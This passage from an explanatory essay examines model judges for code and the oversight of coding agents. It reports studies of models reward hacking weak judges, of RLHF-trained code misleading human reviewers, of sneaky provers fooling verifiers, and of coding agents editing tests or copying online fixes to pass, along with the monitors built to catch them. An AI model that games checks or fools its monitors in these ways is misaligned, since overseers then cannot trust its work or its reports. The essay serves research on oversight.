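The researchers therefore added a rule that makes the pipeline abstain if the questions are the same for both solutions. It then answered 50.6% of the comparisons and was right on 36.9% of those. The published figures imply that it had been right on only about 4% of the comparisons it now declined. The single model was still far more accurate, at 73.4% of all comparisons, so a team would do better to use it instead of the pipeline.

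Abstaining is useful when a person can take over the undecided cases and the remaining verdicts are good enough to use. The rule did not fully meet either condition here, because it left half of the comparisons undecided and most of the remaining verdicts were wrong. It can detect when two sets of questions are identical, but not when two different sets both leave out even-length lists.

### Calibrating with some labelled cases

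A team that can get some labels can use them to measure how a judge errs and then correct for it. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tried this at the National University of Singapore in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models. The judges were assessing comments about code rather than the code itself.

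Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, their overall accuracy still looked good.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each had missed 80% of it independently, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. Rejecting a comment once four judges rejected it worked better than a majority vote, but still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

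Jain and colleagues therefore estimated each judge's two error rates and used them to correct the overall result. The share of a model's feedback that a judge accepts should be

P = g × a + (1 − g) × f

where g is the share that is really valid, and a and f are the judge's acceptance rates for valid and invalid feedback. Solving for g gives

g = (P − f) / (a − f)

If a judge with a = 0.96 and f = 0.75 accepts 94% of a new model's feedback, g is 0.19 / 0.21, or about 90%. If it accepts 93%, g is about 86%. The correction is fragile with a judge this poor, because each percentage point of error in the acceptance rate P becomes almost five points of error in g.

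The full method fits this equation to all 14 models and all 14 judges at once. Without labels, it was off by as much as 15.8 percentage points, because many combinations of error rates fit the same verdicts equally well. Labels for one model's feedback made it about as accurate as the best voting rule, and labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points.

The average error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it sounds. Calibrating on five models leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is an average over six single tests, whereas the 2.8 points reported for the best voting rule is the worst of six. The six models were also very similar, with five of them giving between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing the median of the other five models, without using the judges, would have been off by only 1.8 points on average.

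The method needed many labels. Five models' feedback amounts to roughly 5,000 comments, and labelling the feedback of the five models added for this study took about 200 hours. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model it judges. *CodeJudgeBench* gives reason to doubt this for code, because judges did worse on solutions by a stronger programmer. The corrected figure applies only to a model's output as a whole, so it doesn't show which of the accepted comments are wrong.

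A smaller random sample can still rule out a very bad judge. If a judge rejects all 30 incorrect programs in a sample, a team can be 95% confident that the judge's false acceptance rate is below about 10%. But finding 30 incorrect programs may take a lot of labelling. If 7.5% of the programs are incorrect, the team would need to label about 400 randomly chosen programs.

Jain and colleagues suggest saving effort by labelling the cases on which judges disagree most. This works well for finding individual mistakes but poorly for measuring how reliable the judges are, because it would have left out the quarter of the invalid feedback that all 14 judges missed. To find such errors, people also have to check a random sample of the cases on which all the judges agree.

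## What happens when code is shaped to win the judge's approval

Researchers measure a judge's error rates on code they have collected, most of which was written without input from the judge. Those rates can change sharply once the judge's verdicts are used to select code or to train a model to write it.

Wrong code can look right for three reasons. The first is accident. The median function from the first section is short, tidy and clearly named, but its author forgot about lists of even length. The second is training that rewards approval. A model rewarded whenever a judge accepts its code will write more of whatever the judge accepts, including the kinds of wrong code the judge misses, even without any plan to deceive. The third is intent, where a person or a model wants wrong code to be accepted. A judge's error rate on accidental bugs is poor evidence of how well it would judge code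 from such an author.

### Why measured error rates stop applying

An agent can get a wrong program past a good judge just by submitting new attempts until one is accepted. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of incorrect programs, and an agent faces a task it can't solve. If the judge's mistakes on different attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong program is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, after 20 attempts and over 99% after 100. The error rate per attempt is still 5%, but every program the judge accepts for this task is wrong.

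Training has a similar effect. Suppose a model writes 1,000 median functions, of which 500 are correct, 475 don't sort the list and 25 mishandle lists of even length. The judge rejects every function that doesn't sort and accepts the rest. It accepts 25 of the 500 wrong functions, so its false acceptance rate is 5%. If training then removes everything the judge rejects, the model writes 25 wrong functions for every 500 correct ones, and its success rate rises from 50% to 95%. But the judge accepts all of the remaining wrong functions, so its false acceptance rate rises to 100% even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

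So training on an imperfect judge's verdicts can improve a model a lot, but it leaves behind the errors that the judge can't find. A team that kept quoting the original 5% would be badly wrong about what the judge could still catch, even though the model had improved.

In this example the bug only persists, but it can also become more common if wrong code that the judge accepts is easier to produce than correct code. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a trained model gains reward by exploiting flaws in the scorer without doing the task.

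### Programs that passed the reviewers' tests

The best-known experiment on this problem used people as the judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a model on an automatic score that approximates people's approval. They took their programming task from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each.

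The researchers first watched how people check programs, and found that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore based the model's reward on only the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people and above the 0.49 for the full test suite. No model judge took part, but the reward still measured whether a program would satisfy a hurried reviewer rather than whether it was correct.

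Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both times, they wrongly approved 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after.

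The students took care with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests than they did for programs from before training. But the trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on testing than on reading. The wrong programs could pass all three to five of the tests they wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

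Part of the effect may come from flaws in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit encourages dense programs, which are harder to read. When they fixed similar faults in one of the original paper's question-answering experiments and reran it with a newer model, reward hacking disappeared and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

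They did not rerun the programming experiment or any of the work with human reviewers, and they accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. One of the original comparisons suggests that the limits aren't the whole explanation. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on the full test suites, it solved more problems, and its wrong programs misled people far less often. If that model worked under the same limits, as seems likely, the weak reward explains much of the difference.

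### Training a checker against a misleading solver

If training exposes a judge's blind spots, the judge can be trained on them too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote worked solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each one was. Training rewarded the prover for convincing solutions, which had to be correct when it played a helpful role and wrong when it played a sneaky one.

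The training ran in rounds:

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by the provers of all earlier rounds and the known answers to the problems.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against that verifier.
3. They added the new solutions, including the ones that had fooled the verifier, to the training material for the next round.

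Their goal resembles the soundness and completeness of a test oracle, but is stricter than a low error rate. A verifier v is sound if v(x, z) = 0 for every problem x and every incorrect solution z that any prover of the same kind could write. A sound verifier must therefore reject even the wrong answer most likely to fool it, whereas an ordinary false acceptance rate is an average over a sample of wrong answers.

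No verifier reached that standard, but the verifiers did become harder to fool. When the researchers trained separate attackers against them, the attackers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, while one with a thousandth could still be fooled several rounds later.

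A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the result. This is awkward for coding teams, which may well want to use their strongest model both to write code and to judge it.

The sneaky solutions that still fooled the judge contained subtler flaws. People with limited time also got worse at spotting these flaws, according to a pilot study that the researchers say was flawed in its design. The helpful solutions became easier for people to judge correctly, but the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

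Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the tax by training one model only to solve problems and using a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while the paper's version of the older method scored 22.3%. The models were small, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

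The idea is harder to apply to programs. A script can confirm that a translated maths solution kept the original answer by comparing two numbers. Confirming that a translated program behaves like the original means comparing the two on every input, which is nearly as hard as judging the original program.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) applies part of the idea to code, though without a deliberately misleading solver. It trains one model to write both programs and tests that break them. A trusted solution must pass a good test, and the faulty candidate must fail it. For the median function, the input [1, 2, 3, 4] with the expected output 2.5 meets both conditions. The same input with the expected output 3 meets neither, so a model that misunderstands medians can't earn a reward for it. Like the prover-verifier games, the method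 needs trusted answers during training.

### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A judge can have many flaws that no model ever exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin of Columbia University asked whether researchers can tell in advance which one a model will find. Their answer, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), is a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = p × FPR

Here p is how often the model produces a certain pattern before training, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A model can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge sometimes rewards it. In their experiments the model wrote 256 answers at each training step, so the expected number of rewards per step from each pattern was 256 × p × FPR. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is wrongly accepted 30% of the time yields about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3%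 of answers and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time yields only about 0.7. The first should come to dominate the model's answers sooner, even though the judge wrongly accepts the second more often.

The patterns were crude. They included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and bare assertions that the answer was correct. The model being trained, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, worked on maths problems with whole-number answers, and its only reward was the judge's verdict. Each judge received the reference answer, so none was reference-free.

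The model almost never produced these patterns on its own. They made up 19 of 174,760 answers, and in three control runs no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns beforehand by fine-tuning the model on data in which each pattern made up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples.

They then ran 36 training runs with seven judges. In 12 of these, the model began to exploit the judge, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's false acceptances would have been right in 6 of those 12 runs, and predictions based only on the model's habits in 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that one of the simpler measures would give the wrong answer. Exposure gave the right answer in all six.

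The more accurate of two related judges was exploited more often:

| Judge | Accuracy on the model's ordinary answers | Accepts "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" | Runs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 63% | 61% | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% | 1 of 3 |

Measuring accuracy didn't reveal the problem because ordinary answers almost never consist of a single bracket. These runs all used hard problems, where exploitation was most likely. Larger judges weren't always harder to exploit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger judge released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while the small xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems and was never exploited.

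Exploitation occurred only on problems that the model usually got wrong. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, GRPO reinforces each accepted answer with a strength of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This is about 2.5 for an exploit that is the only accepted answer, but only about 0.35 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts seven of the eight. On easy problems, an exploit competes with many correct answers that earn the same reward.

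This comparison also suggests what to expect with code. On average, training strengthens a pattern only if the judge accepts answers containing it more often than the model's other answers to the same problem. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of all attempts at a median function, but only 40% of those that mishandle even-length lists. Training on its verdicts should then make the bug rarer. On a task that the model can hardly solve, the judge might accept only 5% of all attempts, and a bug that it accepts 40% of the time would become more common. Models also write plausible bugs without anyone planting them. But nobody has yet tested exposure with code, reference-free judges or a large model, and Lyu and colleagues looked only for patterns that were already known.

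### Tests can be gamed too

Running tests doesn't remove the problem, because a model can learn to exploit them too. The Qwen Team, which argues that checking code has become harder than writing it, describes this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It trained coding agents by reinforcement learning on real software issues, using test results as the reward. Some agents looked up the original fix online, edited the tests, or wrote code that passed only the tests they could see.

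The team had already removed later fixes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. After that, tampering with the tests no longer helped, and runs that involved it passed less often than average. Finding a copy of the solution still helped. It happened in only 4.3% of runs, but 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all runs, so training on test results alone would tend to encourage it.

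The team used two remedies. Before training, a model judge discarded tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that didn't match those instructions. During training, a monitor logged each agent's commands, network use and edits, compared them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward when it found a match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of new runs and added any new tricks to the list.

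The paper's introduction credits both remedies with the results, but the detailed comparison switches only the monitor on and off. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of issues | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests using a suspicious shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

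The agent trained without the monitor scored almost eight points higher on the tests, but over 40% of its passes involved a suspicious shortcut. The improvement from training with the monitor is hard to measure exactly, because the same monitor was also used to identify shortcuts. If the agent learned a trick that the monitor didn't flag, passes that relied on it would be counted as honest.

In a second experiment, where the task was to build web pages, a judge that saw the pages run was harder to exploit than judges that didn't. Judges that relied on source code and fixed screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and models trained with them wrote longer and longer code. For the judge that saw pages run, one model planned a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a real browser carried them out, and another model scored the recording together with the source code. Models trained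 with this judge got better test scores, and their code stayed about the same length. The result applies only partly to correctness, because the quality of a web page is partly a matter of taste.

Some agents also didn't get worse when trained on verdicts from judges that never run code. Zeng and colleagues saw no decline in a short run rewarded with Dockerless. When Xu and colleagues trained an agent with R4P as its only reward, the share of issues it solved rose by 10 percentage points within 300 steps, and its test results improved as its reward rose. But the agent trained on SWE-RM's score alone fell behind only later in training, so a judge that works well in a short run may still be unsafe for a long one.

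### Withholding explanations, demanding evidence and renewing the judge

The easiest defence is to hide the author's explanations and comments from the judge, because a model rewarded for approval could learn which comments win it. Removing comments reduced accuracy only slightly in *CodeJudgeBench*, but the code itself can still mislead a reviewer. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students saw only the problem and the program, and the trained model's code still fooled them more often.

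A stronger defence is to accept only evidence that someone can check without trusting the author. If an agent reports that its median function handles lists of even length, the judge can run it on [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of relying on the claim. The tests should also be hard for the author to predict. The students did run the code, but their tests were much like the ones the model had trained on. It would have been harder for wrong code to pass tests that used random inputs or were kept out of training.

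Even a formal proof needs this kind of protection. Besides the tricks that AxDafny guards against, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for proofs can exclude difficult inputs. For example, it could restrict the median function to lists of odd length, which would make the proof valid without fixing the bug. The method therefore freezes the specification before the model starts and audits what the model submits.

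The judge also has to collect its evidence properly. When the Qwen Team used agents to evaluate whole software projects, some judged the code without running it. Others repaired bugs before scoring the project, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or explained away failures as acceptable behaviour. With an early set of instructions, the evaluator picked the version with the best test results, from up to four versions of a project, 57.9% of the time. A later, clearer set raised this to 67.4%, but a still more detailed set, with long lists of forbidden commands, lowered it to 59.6%.

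The remaining defence is to keep updating the judge as the writer changes. Fixing one flaw at a time achieves little. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their exploited runs with a rule that rejected the first pattern the model had exploited. The model switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Kirchner and colleagues did better by retraining the verifier in every round on the solutions from all earlier rounds, so that it could still catch old tricks while learning to catch new ones. *The Verification Horizon* similarly concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding agent improves, so the checks have to develop along with the agent.

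Renewal requires someone to find out which of the newly accepted programs are wrong. The experiments in mathematics had answer keys for this. A team without tests would need to label a fresh sample of the newest model's code each time, drawn mainly from programs that the judge accepted. The sample can be small compared with what the model writes during training. Lyu and colleagues measured a model's habits from 4,000 answers, about 5% of what it wrote during one run. But a rule could automatically label the patterns they measured, whereas an expert may need hours to find a subtle bug in a single patch.

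## The argument for using model judges to oversee coding agents, premise by premise

Keeping a judge up to date takes expert time, which is the thing model judges are supposed to save. The case for using them in scalable oversight is that they save far more than they use, without letting too many faults through. It rests on five premises:

1. Coding agents write more code than people can review.
2. Checking code takes less ability or effort than writing it.
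3. Judges' verdicts match correctness well enough for the decision at hand.
4. Judges' mistakes differ from the writer's, and they stay bounded when agents are trained on the verdicts.
5. People can use the verdicts without relying on them too much.

If all five premises hold, people who use model judges can keep effective control over software they haven't read. The first premise explains only why people want help, so a team could accept it and still doubt that a model judge is the right kind of help.

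### More code than people can read

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's securities filing. The brief also reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* gave an increase of 8 times for the second quarter. The two figures may not use the same measure, but either increase is large enough to overwhelm reviewers. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague could review 300 lines an hour. Reviewing a day's code would have taken 20 minutes. It would take 2 hours 40 minutes at 8 times the volume and 15 hours at 45 times.

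Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The count is a better measure of reviewers' workload, because reviewers have to read each line whether or not it was worth writing.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) seems to provide contrary evidence. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people remain involved even as AI automates some parts of the work. But a person can be involved in a change without reviewing it, for example by telling an agent which function to change and never reading the result. Anthropic's figures also show both automation and human involvement. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August and collaborated on about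 90%, always under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at the time, and nobody can closely read the output of that many.

Agents also fail too often for their work to go unchecked. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

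A company could limit its agents to producing what its reviewers can read, but the leading companies haven't done so. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced an automated reviewer in March, described human review as a bottleneck and said that reviewers were skimming many changes instead of reading them closely. The first premise therefore holds for the companies that use agents most heavily, though the volume results from their own decisions about speed.

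### Whether checking is easier than writing

People in computing have long assumed that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *The Verification Horizon* argues that coding agents are reversing this, because they easily produce complex candidate solutions that remain hard to check reliably. OpenAI's experience with its own code reviewer suggests that checking is still easier. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting an incorrect one usually takes only a specific suspicion and a check. For example, a median function has to work for every list, but a reviewer who suspects that it mishandles lists of even length needs to try only one such list.

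To test this, they collected faults that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had confirmed. They then had a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, look for those faults with different reasoning budgets. Even when it used a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious faults. A bigger budget mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

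The advantage was smaller on model-written code. As the budget shrank, the reviewer's recall (the share of known faults it found) fell faster on this code than on human-written code. This is unfortunate because the reviewer will mostly check model-written code.

The test also covered only known faults. Suppose the code contains 100 faults and the earlier reviewer found 40. If the new reviewer finds 36 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60, which are probably harder to find, its measured recall is 90% but its true recall is 48%. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't assess new findings without more human checking.

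OpenAI and the Qwen Team, which wrote *The Verification Horizon*, disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly discuss different tasks. OpenAI's evidence is about finding a fault, while the Qwen Team is concerned with showing that code does what somebody wanted. That requires finding every fault that matters and knowing what the person wanted.

Finding one fault in a change is much easier than finding all of them. Suppose a change contains five faults, and a judge has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It finds at least one fault in 99.97% of such changes, which is enough to show that the original code was wrong, but it finds all five in only 33%. If the team fixes what the judge reports and then merges the change, about two out of three such changes still contain a fault, so the judge's review is poor evidence that the repaired code is right.

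*The Verification Horizon* has evidence of the same gap in whole software projects. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of four models tested as evaluators, picked the version with the best results on the original test suite 70.4% of the time. But the 139 versions that it scored as good enough to pass averaged only about 0.62 out of 1 on those tests. Some of the shortfall may not be the evaluator's fault, because the specifications left many details open and the original tests may have required particular ones. Even so, choosing the best version was clearly easier than judging whether a version was good enough to pass.

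Even a judge with plenty of material finds it hard to know what somebody wanted. The Qwen Team had judges inspect programming tasks taken from real repositories. The judges could read the code and the tests and run commands. Their F1 scores were between 91 and 95 out of 100 for deciding whether the instructions were clear, but only 75 to 81 for deciding whether the tests matched the instructions. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the judge couldn't see, and one kind of faulty test required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. Being good at reading code wouldn't help a judge discover that the project's maintainers expected the mistake.

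The second premise also combines a claim about effort with a claim about ability. OpenAI's test is about effort, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. It shows that a model can often find a fault with less work than it took to write the code, but not that a weaker model or a person can check a stronger model's work. Human oversight needs that ability in the long run, and the evidence for it is less encouraging. Judges in *CodeJudgeBench* did worse on solutions by a stronger programmer, and the repository checklists worked best when a stronger model wrote them for a weaker one.

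Even the saving in effort shrinks when the review is thorough. Anthropic's reviewer sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel and then tries to confirm what they find. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external changes a day by October 2025. At Anthropic's prices, 100,000 reviews would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million. That may still be far cheaper than having engineers do the work, but the expense gives teams a reason to use shallow reviews. The test on model-written code suggests that shallow reviews miss more in such code.

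So the second premise is well supported if it means that finding a definite fault often takes less effort than writing the code. But that isn't enough to support the argument when a team treats a lack of complaints from the judge as approval.

### Accuracy and shared mistakes

Whether judges are accurate enough depends on how a team uses their verdicts. They are accurate enough to choose among several attempts, where even a mediocre judge usually beats a random choice, and to decide which changes a person should read first. The best judges also rarely accept incorrect contest programs. But those programs come with precise specifications, and judges do much worse on changes to real repositories. For now, the third premise therefore fails if a team relies on the verdicts to merge important changes that nobody has read.

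Companies already use model judges' verdicts to measure progress as well. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its engineers' most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge decided which sessions counted as successes. A constant bias in the judge would distort the success rate itself more than its change over time. But if newer models write code whose faults are harder for the judge to detect, the measured improvement will overstate the real one.

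The fourth premise, the weakest of the five, concerns that possibility. Different models make many of the same mistakes, and training an agent on a judge's verdicts can push its output toward faults the judge misses. Retraining the judge helps, but no experiment has shown that its errors stay bounded over long training on code.

OpenAI watches for this problem by comparing how authors respond to its reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by its coding agent, Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on both, though they acknowledge that the two sets of changes differ. But if Codex misses the same fault as both writer and reviewer, the fault gets no comment and affects neither the 46% nor the 53%.

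They also recommend using different checkers for training and for deployment. Many false alarms are acceptable in training, where the checker can also see extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to guess what the developer intended, and its false alarms waste people's time. Training an agent on one checker and reviewing its work with another should also make it harder for the agent to learn the reviewer's weaknesses, though how much harder depends on how much the two checkers' weaknesses differ.

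### CriticGPT and the people who used it

The fifth premise is about people, and research on it started with short pieces of code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI to write critiques of code. Their aim was to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, because training on human ratings can't work well if the raters miss the faults. The model, CriticGPT, learned as follows:

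1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug. They were asked to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique found the inserted bug, whether it invented problems, and how helpful it was overall.
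3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
4. In use, the system searched over 28 samples for the best critique, adding a bonus for each passage that a critique objected to. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which found more real bugs and invented more false ones.

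Inserting the bugs gave the researchers a known answer to check critiques against, even for code without tests. CriticGPT found substantially more of these bugs than did contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But bugs people insert differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so the researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural mistakes. On those, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

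The results for people working with CriticGPT matter most for the fifth premise. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of contractors working alone. They often kept or deleted the model's comments but seldom added their own, so they filtered out some of its false alarms but caught few of the bugs it had missed.

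A critique can also influence people when nobody knows the right answer. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on training data, most of it not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that it had found a serious problem. When second contractors rated answers from the flawless group without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found many real problems, but some of the difference could come from persuasion, and some could arise because the 24% covers only answers it objected to, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general.

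The code in these experiments was usually short, and CriticGPT couldn't explore a repository. OpenAI's deployed reviewer can explore one and run code in it. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the diff, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved it further.

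### What a comment is worth

OpenAI deliberately made its reviewer miss slightly more bugs so that a larger share of its comments would be right. In the usual terms, it put precision ahead of recall. The reasoning is that developers stop using a tool that keeps interrupting them for nothing, and a reviewer that nobody uses protects nothing. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

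P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is what the developer saves if the comment is right, C_verification is the cost of checking it, and C_false alarm is the extra damage if it is wrong. The following examples use invented costs in minutes of a developer's time, with 20 minutes of extra damage for each false alarm:

| Comment | Chance it is right | Saved if right | Time to check | Value |
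|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bug | 90% | 120 | 10 | +96 |
| Doubtful bug | 20% | 120 | 10 | −2 |
| Plausible bug that is hard to check | 50% | 120 | 60 | −10 |
| Spelling mistake in a code comment | 99% | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Doubtful bug in a payment system | 20% | 6,000 | 10 | +1,174 |

A comment's value depends on how serious the problem would be as well as how likely the comment is to be right, so a comment that is probably false but concerns a serious problem can be worth more than a true one about a trivial problem. For an ordinary bug that takes ten minutes to check, the break-even point is a 21% chance of being right. It falls to about 0.5% if the bug would waste 6,000 minutes. It therefore makes sense to put precision first for routine code, but doing so could be a mistake for the code that matters most to safety. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance through their own instructions,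 which helps if they know in advance where a serious fault could be.

Checking a comment can also take much longer than ten minutes. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) described comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong, and it took her an hour of close work to see that the reviewer was right. The very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to rate the reviewer's comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

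The formula covers only the comments a reviewer makes. If the reviewer misses a bug that will bring down the payment system, there is nothing to enter in the formula. A team could therefore maximise the total value of its comments, as measured by the developers who read them, without learning how many serious bugs got through.

### Why acted-on comments don't measure missed faults

In OpenAI's own engineering work, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. In Anthropic's newer figures, 16% of changes received substantive comments before it introduced its reviewer, and 54% did by March 2026. The reviewer found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

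These figures are good evidence that developers find the comments useful, but weaker evidence that the comments are right. An author may accept a harmless suggestion just to get a change approved, and an engineer who ignores a false finding may not mark it. Developers can also mark a correct comment as wrong, as someone in Trębacz's position would have done if they had given up after ten minutes.

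How often authors act on a reviewer's comments is almost no evidence of how many faults the reviewer misses. Suppose two reviewers examine the same code, which contains 100 faults. One makes 10 comments, 9 of which identify different real faults and lead to fixes. The other makes 150 comments, 75 of which do. Authors act on 90% of the first reviewer's comments and only 50% of the second's, even though the first misses 91 faults and the second misses 25. Measuring missed faults requires another source of information, such as deliberately planted bugs or later failures.

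Anthropic has published one figure of this kind. The company looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and estimated that its automated reviewer, had it been in use, would have flagged about one in three of them before release. Those bugs had already got past its engineers and other checks, so catching a third is a real improvement. They are also probably harder to find than ordinary bugs, so the reviewer's overall recall may be higher. But the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs known to have caused incidents, even though its findings are almost never marked wrong.

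### What happens after a clean review

A model reviewer can make software less safe even if all of its comments are right, because people may stop checking the code themselves. Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious fault, and human reviewers working alone would catch 50, while a model reviewer would catch 60. If people keep reading as carefully as before, and their misses are independent of the model's, only 20 faults get through (50% × 40% of 100). If people stop reading whenever the model finds nothing, 40 get through. That is still better than 50, but adding the model has stopped only 10 more faults instead of 30. If the model caught fewer than 50, relying on it in this way would let more faults through than human review alone.

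If the model reviewer catches only a third of the faults and people still stop reading after a clean review, 67 out of 100 faults get through, which is worse than having no model reviewer. When people rely on the review this way, the model helps only if it catches more faults than they would have caught themselves.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In her talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already starting to see people do this. The company monitors how often problems remain after a review, and she said this wasn't yet a prominent problem. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, and the agents that wrote the code were improving at the same time.

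Anthropic's reviewer can't approve a change, so the decision stays with a person. If the reviewer misses a bug, the code isn't merged automatically, but the person may still approve it after a glance because the reviewer found nothing. Neither company's account measures how much less carefully people read code after a clean review.

A team could measure this with planted bugs like those used to train CriticGPT. It would choose bugs that the model reviewer misses, show some engineers the code with the model's clean review and others the code alone, and compare how many bugs each group finds. Until somebody does this with working engineers and realistic changes, the fifth premise is plausible when a judge reports a problem but unproven when it reports none.

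### Four alternatives

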